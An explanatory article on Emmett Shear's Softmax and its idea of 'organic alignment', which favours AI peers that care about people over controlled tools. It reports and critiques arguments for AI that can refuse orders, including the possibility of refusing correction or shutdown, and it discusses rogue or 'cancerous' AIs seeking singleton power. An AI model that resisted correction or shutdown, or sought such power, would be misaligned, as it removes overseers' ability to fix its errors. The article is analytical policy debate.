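# Emmett Shear's Softmax and organic alignment: AI as peers instead of controlled tools

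## Who Emmett Shear is and what Softmax set out to do

Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin launched Softmax, an AI research company in San Francisco, in March 2025 to work on alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users want. Most AI companies do this by training a system to obey people or follow written rules. Shear, Softmax's chief executive, expects that approach to fail as AI grows more capable than the people in charge of it. He wants AI systems that care about the people and groups they live among, much as members of a community do, and he calls the process that would produce them organic alignment.

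### Shear before Softmax

Shear, born in 1983, studied computer science at Yale and has spent most of his career in live video. In 2007 he co-founded Justin.tv, a website that began as a round-the-clock broadcast from a camera on co-founder Justin Kan's head. Other people soon opened their own channels. Video games drew a fast-growing audience, and in 2011 the company spun them off as Twitch. Amazon bought Twitch in 2014 for a reported $970 million, and Shear ran it until March 2023. From 2011 he was also a part-time partner at the startup investor Y Combinator.

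His time at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was much shorter. The board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, and named Shear as interim replacement two days later. Shear reportedly threatened to resign if the board could not show him evidence for the dismissal. On November 21 the company agreed to take Altman back. Softmax's website now lists Shear as OpenAI's "extremely interim CEO". He held the job too briefly to show much about how he would run a large AI laboratory.

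Shear was already publicly worried about AI, and has put the probability of it causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at between 5 and 50 percent. The top of that range is ten times the bottom, so the estimate is more an expression of alarm than a forecast. According to Softmax's team page, *Who we are*, he worked as an independent researcher on alignment and agency before co-founding the company.

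### The company, its people and its money

Softmax probably grew out of an earlier company, Stem AI, since the two share two founders. In the trade press article *Former Twitch CEO Emmett Shear has a new AI startup*, Gutelle (2024) reported that Shear and Goldstein were building Stem AI out of public view. According to the data firm PitchBook, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had backed Stem AI that year as part of a $41 million early-stage (seed) round. Softmax's mission and team pages do not mention Stem AI, and the amount Stem AI raised may not match what Softmax had to spend.

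There is little public record of funding for Softmax under its own name. Deep Tech Week, an events directory and therefore a weak source, lists an undisclosed sum in 2025 from investors including a16z, Lionheart Ventures and Plural. Lionheart's involvement is better supported, because its managing partner, David Langer, sits on Softmax's board. In October 2026 Softmax described itself as an independent research lab and said it was supported by "a small group of individuals and organizations" who share its goal.

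About ten people worked at Softmax when it launched as part research lab and part aspiring business. In a June 2025 interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025), Shear compared its work to drug research, where a company has no business model until it has discovered something worth selling. He insisted on finding the principles of alignment before trying to scale them up.

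The backgrounds of the other two founders explain much of the company's character. Goldstein co-founded the travel site Hipmunk, then joined the biologist Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University. He studied how cells signal to one another, partly through electricity, and basal cognition, the rudimentary sensing and deciding of very simple living things. Softmax credits him with bringing the organic alignment thesis into its research on groups of AI agents. Bloomin spent two decades building large-scale computing infrastructure at Google, Facebook and the software firm Asana. He also co-founded the Plurality Institute, where he led research on frameworks for multiple AI agents and on governance methods. The collaborators listed on Softmax's early website were similarly varied: Levin, the machine learning researchers Jeff Clune and Ken Stanley, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, and Ken Wilber,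 a writer on spirituality and consciousness.

By late November 2026 Goldstein had left day-to-day leadership for the board, with the title "Board Member and Founder Emeritus". Shear and Bloomin remained as active founders, and the team page listed 21 other people, so the company had roughly doubled but was still small. Two of the 21, Malcolm Handley and S. Alex Smith, came from Asana, as Bloomin had. James Boggs, who holds a doctorate in AI from Michigan, builds ways to evaluate agents. Subhojeet Pramanik works on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, whereas developers usually freeze a model once its training ends. Michael Smith co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization with close ties to the community where much early writing on AI risk appeared. André von Houck works on a game engine, which matters because Softmax does its research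 in games.

### Alignment, and how laboratories pursue it

Alignment is the degree to which an agent's goals match those of a person, group or set of rules. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal or a program. In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, a July 2025 podcast, Shear told McKenzie that an agent has to be aligned with something. "You can't simply be aligned", he said, any more than one can simply be connected. An AI that matches one person's goals will fail to match those of someone who wants the opposite, so calling an AI "aligned" leaves open whom or what it is aligned with.

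Large laboratories combine several methods, one of which starts from human ratings. After a language model learns to predict text, people compare pairs of its answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Further training pushes the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Developers may also write down principles and have an AI judge answers against them, which replaces some of the human rating. Laboratories use oversight to catch what training misses. Staff test a model before release, and people and automated monitors watch it in use. Both the people and the monitors can block an action or shut the system down.

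The training step in the first method is a case of reinforcement learning, which is also the basis of Softmax's research. At each moment an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that fixes how likely it is to take each action in each state. Training alters the policy so as to raise the expected value of

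r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody has to show the agent the right move. It tries things, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners into one environment, so what happens next depends on everyone's actions, and each agent's surroundings include the other agents. Suppose two agents share a food store, which they can fill by gathering and keep only by guarding. If both have learned to gather, guarding becomes more useful, but if both then switch to guarding, nobody gathers food and the store runs out. The best action for each agent depends on what the other has learned, and the other is still learning, so lessons from a thousand earlier rounds can go out of date. Researchers call such an environment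 non-stationary.

Softmax wants this difficulty. In its April 2025 mission statement, *Align to flourish*, the company says that learning one's role from others who are learning theirs takes a very general learning process, as powerful as evolution or culture. The statement also introduces the two terms central to Shear's position.

Softmax uses the term "hierarchical alignment" for making an AI follow a controller, which can be a person, a company or a written set of rules. An AI is aligned in this sense to the extent that it does what the person or company intends, or follows the rules.

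Organic alignment is Softmax's name for the process by which interdependent individuals come to share the goal of their group's flourishing, while each keeps its own identity and role. Softmax takes the term from living things, and its main example is the cells of a body.

The mission statement describes a research plan in stages. Softmax would begin with simple, game-like worlds and try to get agents to align with one another in small groups. TBPN Digest reports that the agents in the early work were small, classic programs without a language model inside. Each successful group would then count as a larger and more capable agent, and the behavior of many such groups would become the training ground for the next stage. After enough rounds, the agents would be able to enter into organic alignment with people. Softmax also wanted a mathematical theory, arguing that builders can put up an impressive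 house by trained intuition but need structural physics for a skyscraper. The plan assumes that what makes small agents cooperate with each other carries over to much more capable agents dealing with humans, which nobody had tested when Softmax wrote it down.

### Why Shear thinks the stakes are high

Shear's reason for urgency is based on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of a universal constructor, which Shear describes to McKenzie as a machine that can build itself from a description of itself. His first example is life. DNA is the description, and the chemistry of the cell reads it and builds another cell. Each copy can differ slightly from the last, and some of the differences make the cell better at copying itself, so the process improves as it repeats, which is how life went from single cells to taking over the planet.

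His second example is language. People can use words to describe behavior, including speaking, and pass the description to others, who can do the same. This is how humans came to dominate other species, and Shear remarks that any other creature had better hope humans like it. Computers are the third example, because source code can describe the programs that process source code. He expects AI models to build further AI models within a lifetime and probably much sooner, though he grants that this is partly "a matter of faith".

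He finds the same sequence each time. A self-copying process comes first, then a stable store that protects it from copying errors, and finally a closed loop in which the system can rebuild itself. In biology, these were self-replicating RNA, then DNA, then the cell. For humans, they were speech, then writing, then software, which is language that executes itself.

McKenzie objected that two earlier cases were too few, because industrial society, with its corporations, also reproduces itself and has spread across nearly the whole earth. Shear replied by distinguishing a new layer from an innovation within an existing one. He compared the corporation to the step from single cells to many-celled animals, a huge change that still happened within biology. He compared AI to the arrival of biology or language or, as a more recent example, writing.

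The comparison is suggestive, but self-copying alone cannot support it. Shear himself counts self-hosting compilers as universal constructors. These programs translate source code, including their own, into a form a computer can run, and they have existed for decades without displacing anybody. Life and language did more than copy themselves. Their copies varied, the better ones spread, and they could act on the world around them. AI that designs better AI would plausibly have all of these properties, though Shear said in 2025 that the models of the day were not quite there.

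He thought the models lacked discernment. Given a measure of success, a model could learn to score well on it, but people still had to notice when the measure was wrong. He guessed that this gap would close in another two or three years, ending the present division of labor in which humans set the goals and AI achieves them.

McKenzie's estimate is lower. In a note to the transcript, he calls AI "likely only on par with the Internet in terms of impact". But he also ranks the internet clearly above medicine and probably above writing, so his view is closer to Shear's than it first appears. Neither man has much of a track record in forecasting events of this size, since, as McKenzie points out, anyone who had predicted the last few would have had to predict the origin of life.

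Even if Shear is right about the size, his comparison doesn't show whether the outcome would be good or bad. Softmax relies on a second argument for that, in its mission statement. It argues that alignment means sharing goals, and that so many different goals are possible that two agents are unlikely to share theirs by chance and have to go through some process to get there. Softmax considers powerful agents that haven't done so very dangerous, and says those that have would make "wonderful friends".

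### Where the vision is set out

Shear has explained his position mostly in conversation, not in a single long treatise. Softmax's *Media*, a list of talks, includes five dated between July 2025 and January 2026. The widest-ranging short summary is *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, from the investor a16z, which covers topics from the objection to control to AI that can refuse harmful requests. HumanX's conference listing, *Emmett Shear*, announces a later talk on how one might measure one being's care for another.

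| Date | Text or talk | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *Align to flourish*, Softmax | Mission, definitions and research plan |
| April 2025 | *The Frame-Dependent Mind*, by Shear with the AI model Sonnet 3.7 | Why reality resists a single description |
| June 24, 2025 | Interview, in summary at TBPN Digest | Research before business |
| July 2025, released in September | Podcast conversation with McKenzie | Universal constructors, control and care |
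| July 28, 2025 | *Scaling Up Organic Alignment* | Technical overview of the simulations |
| September 29, 2025 | *Why Nature Holds the Answer to Alignment*, Win-Win Podcast | Biological models |
| November 17, 2025 | *Building AI That Actually Cares*, a16z Podcast | AI as teammate or tool |
| December 27, 2025 | *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, The Cognitive Revolution | Simulations and the moral status of AI |
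| January 31, 2026 | *Explaining AI to the Humanities*, The Hope Axis | Inner life, art and alignment as a shared direction |
| April 2026 | *Red Button, Blue Button*, by Yatharth Agarwal of Softmax | Teaching AI to cooperate |
| April 8, 2026 | *From Theory to Traction on Aligned AI*, at HumanX | Measuring care and learning to care |

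## Why Shear rejects control and wants AI that can refuse

Shear shares the common fear that the makers of powerful AI will lose control of it, but he thinks things would also go badly if they kept control. He made this case in a debate with Séb Krier, who leads policy development on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind. a16z published the debate in November 2025, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* has the transcript. Shear argued that a very powerful tool is bad whether or not people can control it, and that a being that isn't aligned is bad too. He said the only good outcome is a being "that actually cares about us".

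Shear uses "tool" to mean an AI that carries out its user's intent, and "being" to mean one that has a sense of itself, uses its own judgment and can refuse. He likes tools that are less intelligent than people and wants developers to keep getting better at steering them. His objection begins roughly when AI becomes as able as a person, and it rests on four premises.

### An AI has to be aligned with someone

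Shear's first premise is that an AI can't be aligned in general, only with someone or something. McKenzie gave the example of a member of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, asking an AI for help making the nerve gas sarin. Shear replied that he and McKenzie don't share Hezbollah's goals, so an AI that serves one side fails the other. Developers therefore have to choose what to align the AI with. If they choose the user, it will help the Hezbollah member make sarin. If they choose a written account of good conduct, the AI will meet situations the writers didn't foresee, and Shear expects the writers to have been wrong about some of those they did.

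He also thinks people are still learning what is right. Many societies once accepted slavery and later came to see it as wrong, which he counts as a moral discovery. An AI bound to the earlier rules would have kept enforcing them. Krier relies less on the idea of objective moral truth, but he too doubts that anyone can write the "10 commandments of alignment". He prefers something like liberal democracy, in which people with conflicting values live together and keep revising what they want.

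This premise is mostly sound, but it gives little reason to reject control, because a controlled AI could follow rules that voters amend. Organic alignment also faces the problem, since an AI that cares about one community still has to deal with that community's enemies.

### The abler the subordinate, the worse the orders look

Hierarchical alignment works until the person or the rules in charge are wrong. Softmax argues that this becomes more likely as the subordinate gets smarter. Its mission statement calls the approach a "deceptive trap" because it works best when AI is weak and people need it least.

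Shear cites work-to-rule strikes as evidence that orders only work because people adapt them. In these strikes, employees bring a company to a halt by following their instructions exactly. He told Krier that an AI also has to adapt its orders, because a user's instruction is a description of a goal, and the AI has to infer the goal from it. A robot that infers the wrong goal might clean a room by putting the baby in the trash.

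A small calculation makes the premise more exact. Suppose a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question. The person is right with probability p, the AI with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the person is the one in error is

(1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

Suppose the person is right 90 percent of the time (p = 0.9). If the AI is right 70 percent of the time (q = 0.7), the person is wrong in about 21 percent of their disagreements. That share rises to half if q is 0.9 and to about 92 percent if q is 0.99. The person makes no more mistakes, but always deferring to the person means rejecting more good advice as the AI becomes more accurate.

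The calculation assumes that the AI and its superior both want the right answer to the same question. An AI that wants something else will disagree for reasons unrelated to being right, and greater ability will only make it better at getting its way. So the premise supports trusting an able AI over its superior only if the AI's goals already match ours, which is what alignment was supposed to achieve.

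Control can also improve as models do. In scalable oversight, people use AI to help supervise AI, such as by having one model check another's work for errors. In the calculation, p rises along with q. Scalable oversight also largely fits Softmax's description of organic alignment as a constant learning process in which smarter agents get better at aligning themselves.

In 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that alignment was falling behind capabilities and that models were quickly becoming harder to monitor, according to the newsletter issue *AI 185: Preference Cascade*. His warning supports Shear's doubts about control, but it also raises a problem for Shear's alternative. If people can't follow an AI's reasoning, they will struggle to check whether it cares about them.

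### Obedient tools outrun their users' wisdom

Shear argues that even if people could control AI perfectly, their wishes are not reliable enough to be carried out by a tool with immense power. He compares this to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop.

Most power comes from getting other people to listen, which puts a rough check on its misuse. A mad king eventually loses his followers or gets assassinated. Someone with a superhuman AI tool would not need followers, so that check would disappear. Shear compares such a tool to the atomic bomb, which nobody would hand out to everyone, and he thinks some tools are too dangerous even for a whole society to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone because its makers would fail to control its goals. Shear agrees about the danger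 if they fail, but thinks success would be dangerous too.

The point about followers is a good one. Tyrants have always needed soldiers, clerks and informers, some of whom refuse orders. The nerve gas example is weaker, because a developer can train an otherwise obedient model to refuse that request.

### Central control invites tyranny

Somebody then has to decide what the model refuses, and Shear sees the political danger there. He told McKenzie that a system of control aligns an AI to "someone else's rules for you". He asked listeners to imagine a car, a toaster and a house that all obeyed the government's chain of command, or some company's. Mass surveillance used to need so many people that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had to recruit much of society to watch the rest. He thinks that inefficiency is why such a system couldn't last. AI of human ability would remove the need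 for those recruits.

A government has already punished an AI company for blocking such uses. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a national security threat to the supply chain. They also banned it, and any business that uses it, from government contracts. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* attributes this to Anthropic's refusal to allow domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons beyond human control. Shear is right that powerful people will ask for these uses, but here the company in charge of the model refused, so central control was the obstacle to them. A government can also stop buying AI that refuses on its own, just as easily as it stopped buying from Anthropic.

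In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) responds to the same fear with a different remedy. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants AI capabilities spread as widely as possible. Shear thinks it would be wildly dangerous to give everyone uncontrolled tools as powerful as chemical or biological weapons. Because he rejects both central control and unrestricted access, he concludes that developers should stop making AI that powerful as a tool.

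Shear would accept one law, which would cap how powerful AI tools may become and ban centralized systems of control inside them. He thinks it would gain some time, and that the rest of the problem is almost entirely engineering.

Such a law would be hard to write. Shear himself says that the difference between tools and beings is gradual, so a company could escape the cap by calling its strongest model a being. Remote off switches and monitors that block requests for sarin are forms of centralized control, so if the ban covered them, it would remove the defenses against the misuse that worries him.

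### Soldiers, and refusals that are mistaken

Shear's model for a safe AI is a soldier. He says a country is better off because its army isn't made up of perfect rule-followers. American soldiers obey the chain of command because they believe that doing so serves America, and he is fairly confident that most would choose America if the two conflicted. McKenzie added that the military's legal code is a very small part of what holds it together, compared with its traditions and the moral training of its officers.

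But soldiers who put the country above the chain of command also carry out coups. Officers who seize a capital usually say they are saving the nation, and some of them believe it. To prevent coups, stable democracies rely on courts-martial, civilian command and a plotter's need for many other soldiers to go along, as well as on loyalty.

That last safeguard may not carry over to AI. Soldiers differ, so one officer's bad judgment seldom spreads to everyone, but a million copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once. Shear's answer is to have hundreds of millions or billions of AIs, each learning continually from its own surroundings, so that others remain if one goes wrong. This depends on a kind of continual learning that, he admitted in 2025, nobody knew how to keep stable.

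It also matters what the AI refuses. If it wrongly declines to write a harmless program, the user loses some time and goes elsewhere, but if it wrongly refuses correction or shutdown, people can no longer fix the error, including any error in the values that led it to refuse. Shear assumes that some beings will turn criminal and wants an AI police force to catch them. Someone would have to decide which refusals are crimes and have the power to act on that decision, so his proposal would still involve a good deal of control.

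### An AI that refuses harm but accepts shutdown

Shear's list of outcomes leaves out an AI that refuses harmful requests but lets people correct it or switch it off. Such an AI would be like a conscientious objector, who won't take part but doesn't fight the people giving the orders. It could refuse to help with sarin without being a peer to humans.

The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks the interesting debate is about where in this middle ground AI should be. He described the two extremes to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. One is a hammer, which will hit a nail or a head, and the other is an AI with wholly its own goals, which helps when it gets paid or feels like it.

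The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has worked out a plan for part of that range. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) begins by getting an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, meaning situations in which it has no real chance of successfully going rogue. He wants its motivation to still hold when it does have the chance. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) adds that the AI's underlying motives may be quite alien, as long as it follows instructions safely where it matters. If he is right, safety doesn't require a being that cares.

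The weak point is that behavior learned in safe situations may not carry over to dangerous ones. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes Pachocki's view that generalization is the fundamental challenge of alignment, since smarter models meet situations less and less like their training, where their trained values may not hold. A model that accepted shutdown in every test might resist it when the stakes were real. The same problem would apply to care that an AI learned in simulations.

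Bloomin and Shear wrote two essays on trust in October 2026, the newest statement of Softmax's case. *The Field of AI Alignment* surveys the main approaches, including what each one assumes, who funds it and where it is weakest. *Origins of Trust*, in Softmax's *Essays and research*, argues that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and distinguishes two theories of where that trust comes from. The claim about trust applies to the conscientious objector, because people would have to trust it to accept shutdown when they most needed it to.

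An AI that refuses harm but accepts shutdown also doesn't settle the political problem. It would protect much better against terrorists than against a tyrannical government, which could switch off a model that refused to spy and replace it with one that complied.

### Reciprocity

Shear expects care between people and AIs to be mutual. People judge whether they belong to a group partly by whether its members treat them as if they do, and he thinks AIs will do the same. If people treat AIs like "slave tools", the AIs will correctly infer that they are not part of the group, and they will have no reason to want it to flourish. His argument is about future systems. He told McKenzie that today's models lack the training and the capacity for this, and he isn't asking anyone to "treat Claude like it's your friend".

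Any AI that learns from how people act toward it could plausibly make this inference, but its response would depend on whether it wants to belong. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes two camps that disagree about a similar question. One expects powerful future AIs to have a humanlike drive for other people's approval, and the other expects them to pursue their goals without it. An AI with this drive might respond to good treatment with loyalty, while one without it would learn only that people had become less cautious.

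Another case for reciprocity doesn't depend on getting anything back. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues that humanity should align itself with AI's needs as well as the reverse. This assumes that AIs have needs, the point on which Shear and Krier disagreed most sharply.

### Krier's case that AGI can stay a tool

Shear said that something that is steered and can't steer back is a slave if it is a being and a tool if it is not. Parents control their children, but children also steer their parents, as when a child's crying gets a parent out of bed at night. Shear worries that developers will repeat an old mistake by deciding that something that talks and works like a person doesn't count.

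Shear thinks that anything that behaves in every way like a being is one, because behavior is his only evidence that the people around him are beings. He says he can predict ChatGPT and Claude better by treating them as beings, though not very smart ones. Later in the same conversation, he said that chatbots aren't beings yet and have no coherent self. The two remarks are consistent only because he thinks the change from tool to being is gradual.

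Krier thinks that even an AGI or a superintelligence can remain a tool, an extension of human agency that people are free to run around the clock. He considers it almost a category error to ask how humans should live alongside it. He doesn't think more intelligence automatically earns a system more care, and he doubts that the right computation is enough to make a mind. In his view, a model that outputs "I'm hungry" isn't in the same position as a hungry person. He also thinks a machine has a different relation to its body because a program, unlike a person, can be copied.

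Shear granted that deleting one of many identical copies does no harm. He then asked what Krier could observe that would change his mind about a single program in an android body that walks and talks like a person. Krier said he was open to it but would have to think. Shear pressed him, saying that a belief no observation could change is an article of faith and that being wrong here would be a moral disaster. Krier answered that mistakes in both directions cause harm, and that he wouldn't apply a precautionary principle to everything he couldn't disprove.

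Krier never named a test for whether an AI is a person, which is a gap in his position. Shear proposed one that starts with getting to know the AI over a long time. If he came to care about it, and it kept acting like a person however much he probed it, he would conclude that it was one. Krier called this a little circular and asked about a very lifelike video game character. Krier also wanted to look inside the system, and Shear agreed that it would matter whether it had a model of itself or was just a big lookup table.

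Shear's fuller test has six layers. He would first look for states that a system keeps returning to, as a body returns to its normal temperature. If the system also tracks how far it has strayed from them, and whether things are getting better or worse, he would credit it with pleasure and pain and give it some of the care he gives an animal. The upper layers repeat this pattern over longer periods, first as lasting moods that the system shifts between and then as something like thought. He is sure that today's language models would not show all six. Krier would not be convinced even by a system that did, because he doesn't accept that the right structure is enough for experience.

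### Where others stand

Shear hopes for a society in which AIs are people's peers, while Microsoft is pursuing the kind of control he opposes. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, set up a team to build superintelligence that is subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. The company wants these systems to serve people without replacing them, and to keep humans dominant.

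Anthropic has moved slightly closer to Shear's view of how people should treat models. In August 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse, though it says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The feature gives the models no say over their training or shutdown, so it falls well short of the two-way relationship Shear has in mind.

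Suleyman objects to the whole line of thought. In an August 2025 essay on AI that seems conscious, he called the study of model welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". He worries that many people will come to believe AIs are conscious and campaign for their rights and welfare. He therefore wants developers to avoid building AI that appears to have a self, whereas Shear thinks AI needs a well-developed sense of self to be safe.

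David "davidad" Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British government program on mathematical guarantees for AI safety, holds a similar view. He now puts his hopes in coalitions of aligned AIs, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He also warns against thinking of AI as a tool, because "tools don't lie to you but creatures do". The post *Do we have to train AI as a creature in order to use it as a tool?* quotes that line and rejects it, arguing that thinking of AI as a tool helps people keep it from manipulating them or displacing their relationships.

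Before Softmax existed, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *AI and Trust* (2023) that people would think of AIs as friends when they are really services, and that the corporations controlling them would take advantage of the confusion. Shear wants AIs that really would be something like friends, but they would still run on hardware whose owner could alter or delete them.

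## How organic alignment is supposed to hold a society of humans and AIs together

Shear thinks a group stays together mainly because its members want it to. Most people don't want to be criminals, he told McKenzie, and most cells don't turn cancerous. Police and immune systems catch the exceptions when care, which he calls "the real system," fails. He expects the same principles to apply to any group of learning agents, and he gives ant colonies, human teams and the cells of a body as examples in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*.

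### From dependence to care

Organic alignment starts with interdependence. Members of a group affect one another so strongly that an observer can predict their behavior better by treating the group as one thing with its own goals. Shear calls such a group a whole. Bodies, families and firms are all wholes.

Members then specialize, which makes them depend on each other even more. Liver cells and muscle cells do very different things, but Softmax argues that at a deeper level they share the goal of the organism's flourishing. Shear thinks this shared goal comes automatically, because an agent that depends on a whole can't avoid wanting it to do well.

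Finally, each member adjusts its own behavior to stay part of the whole, using a model of itself, a model of the whole, and some sense of how close it is to dropping out. Shear's example is a cell that kills itself after exposure to a cancer-causing chemical. He calls this tendency care, and it requires only that the cell act as if it cares, not that it feel anything.

The work of staying aligned never ends. In his debate with Krier on The Cognitive Revolution, Shear said that families constantly renew the ties between their members, and that cells keep deciding what job the body needs from them. An AI whose good values were fixed when it was built would therefore not be organically aligned.

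The step from dependence to a shared goal is the weakest. An employee who depends on a firm may want it to thrive, or may want to get as much out of it as possible before leaving. Even someone who does want the firm to thrive can let colleagues do the work.

Shear also uses "care" in a weaker sense, which can obscure this problem. He told Krier that care is a weighting of attention over states of the world, and guessed that for a learning agent it amounts to how strongly a state correlates with reward. He pointed out that people can care about their enemies in this sense and still wish them harm. An AI could likewise pay close attention to people without wanting them to flourish.

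### Cells, dogs and people

Shear distinguishes three levels of alignment. Cells are aligned but don't know it. Dogs know they belong to a pack and seem happy about it, but they don't ask whether it is the right pack. Humans do ask, and they join and leave teams, weigh one loyalty against another, and sometimes abandon their families.

Shear wants AI at the human grade or above. A cell has no good response when something goes wrong, and a dog can't cope when its pack wants something different from another pack. He credits the human grade with humanity's dominance, since a lone human is only "kind of okay" but humans coordinate better than any other animal. He thinks babies learn to align with others before they learn to walk, and that people invented corporations partly to get better at aligning.

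But an agent that can choose which whole to belong to can also choose to leave, unlike a liver cell, which can't decide to join a different body. The third grade lets an AI handle conflicting loyalties, but something else has to make it choose loyalty to people.

### The attractor basin as a game

Shear describes members of a whole as sitting in an attractor basin, the range of states from which a system returns to the same stable pattern. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, but a hard push sends it over the rim. The following game is an illustration and comes from neither Shear nor Softmax.

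Members of a large group meet in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or acts alone. Cooperating pays 4 if the partner also cooperates and 0 if not. Acting alone pays 3 either way. If a share x of the others cooperate, cooperating pays 4x on average, so it is the better choice only when

4x > 3, or x > 3/4

Suppose members gradually switch to whatever benefits them more. A group in which everybody cooperates can lose just under a quarter of its cooperators and still recover. If it loses more, the rest gradually stop cooperating too.

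Policing widens the basin. If it cuts the payoff from acting alone to 2, the threshold share of cooperators falls to 1/2, and cooperation can survive the loss of almost half the cooperators. Greater individual power narrows the basin. If a member becomes so capable that acting alone yields 4.5, that member never gains by cooperating, because cooperation yields only 4 even when everyone else cooperates.

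Now add care. Suppose each member also counts the partner's payoff, with a weight c that runs from 0 for indifference to 1 for caring about the partner as much as oneself. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 4 + 4c. A partner who acts alone gets the same amount whatever the member does, so care changes nothing in that case. If acting alone pays s, cooperation is the better choice when

x > s / (4 + 4c)

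| Payoff from acting alone | Share of cooperators needed, no care (c = 0) | Share needed, some care (c = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (with policing) | more than 1/2 | more than 1/3 |
| 3 | more than 3/4 | more than 1/2 |
| 4.5 (with greater power) | cooperation never pays | more than 3/4 |
| 7 (with much greater power) | cooperation never pays | cooperation never pays |

In this game, caring half as much about a partner as about oneself works as well as the policing did. It also keeps a member in the group when acting alone is worth 4.5, at which point a selfish member would leave. This is a good reason to want care and not just mutual dependence. But at that level of care, cooperation is no longer worthwhile once acting alone is worth 6. To keep cooperating, an AI whose power kept growing would have to care more and more, or value the group in a way that no payoff could outweigh.

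### Billions of local, mortal AIs

Shear wants billions of AIs, each raised among particular people, and doesn't expect to build one aligned AI for everybody, because nobody is directly connected to all of humanity. A person belongs to a family, the family to a neighborhood, the neighborhood to a city, and so on. He thinks an AI would have to become aligned with the larger groups through the smaller ones, without skipping any.

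Shear sees a faint version of this in Claude, since each conversation belongs to one user. But when he spoke to McKenzie in 2025, a conversation could hold at most 200,000 tokens (word fragments), and the next one began with no memory of it. The AIs he wants would grow up in one place and learn from the results of their actions. He calls this an engineering challenge first and a parenting challenge second.

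The AIs would also have to keep learning, because families and countries keep changing, but Shear doubts that any model could do so forever. He thinks every learning system ages, building up structure as it learns until it can no longer adapt when its situation changes, and he sees the same thing happen to corporations. He proposes a form of succession in which developers would compress an AI from its competent years into a "seed crystal" and grow a new one from that.

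Shear calls the result digital biology, or something like a child species. It would exist alongside ordinary AI tools and run on the same hardware, but the two would be as different as a tree and a human are despite both using DNA. People would have to give up the dream of a godlike AI that solves everything and accept AIs that might be superhuman but would have many human problems.

Two AIs that each cared deeply about one side of a feud could make it worse. Shear relies on their attachment to wider circles to restrain them, as it sometimes restrains people. McKenzie is optimistic about the human record, because communities once worked only up to about 150 people and some eight billion now live in a mostly functioning world society. But people had all of recorded history to develop the schools, governments and companies behind this, and McKenzie said people at the conference where they were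 speaking expected to have perhaps three to fifteen years for AI.

### Cancer and coups

Many writers on AI risk fear a singleton, a single agent that holds decisive power over the world. Shear thinks an AI that tries to become one has already gone wrong in the way a cancer cell has, by growing without limit at the expense of the whole it belongs to. He said he wouldn't press a button that made him an all-powerful god if that was incompatible with loving his family. He hopes most AIs would refuse for the same reason, but he expects some wouldn't, "because you still get cancer".

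In an exchange on Twitter, Shear said that failures of organic alignment look like cancer, while failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. A coup captures the chain of command, and everything below then obeys the new ruler. A cancer starts with one cell and has to spread, which gives the body time to respond. The disadvantage of organic alignment is that every agent has to keep aligning itself and can make a mistake at any step.

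The critic Shear was talking to asked whether this depends on attack not being much easier than defense. Shear replied that bodies need both cells that are good at staying aligned and an immune system for when they fail. He added that an AI trying to become a singleton has a cancerous goal. The critic answered that if attackers have a big enough advantage, the immune system will be paper-thin and give a false sense of security.

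The critic is right, and calling the attacker a cancer doesn't make it easier to stop. If there were a billion AIs and one in a million went wrong each year, there would be 1,000 rogue AIs a year. The defenders could handle that if each could do about as much harm as a human criminal, but they might not if a single one could design a pandemic. Care reduces the number of attackers, but the defenders still have to stop all of them if one successful attack is enough to destroy society.

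Cancer is also not a very reassuring model of failure. About one person in five develops it in their lifetime. Humanity survives because a cancer almost always stays in one body, and there are billions of others. A world society of humans and AIs would be a single body, so if a cancer killed it, there would be no others left.

### What keeps cells and bees in line

Biologists describe cancer much as Shear does. In 80,000 Hours' *Athena Aktipis on why cancer is actually one of the fundamental phenomena*, Aktipis, who wrote *The Cheating Cell*, considers a functioning body the opposite of cancer. In her account, cancer breaks down each foundation of the cooperation that made many-celled life possible. Cells multiply when they shouldn't, fail to die when they should and stop doing their share of the work.

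Some evidence also supports his view that the immune system is mostly a backup. Transplant patients, who take drugs that suppress their immune systems, get cancer roughly twice as often as other people. That is a serious increase, but most of their cells still don't become cancerous, so something other than the immune system must do much to prevent cancer.

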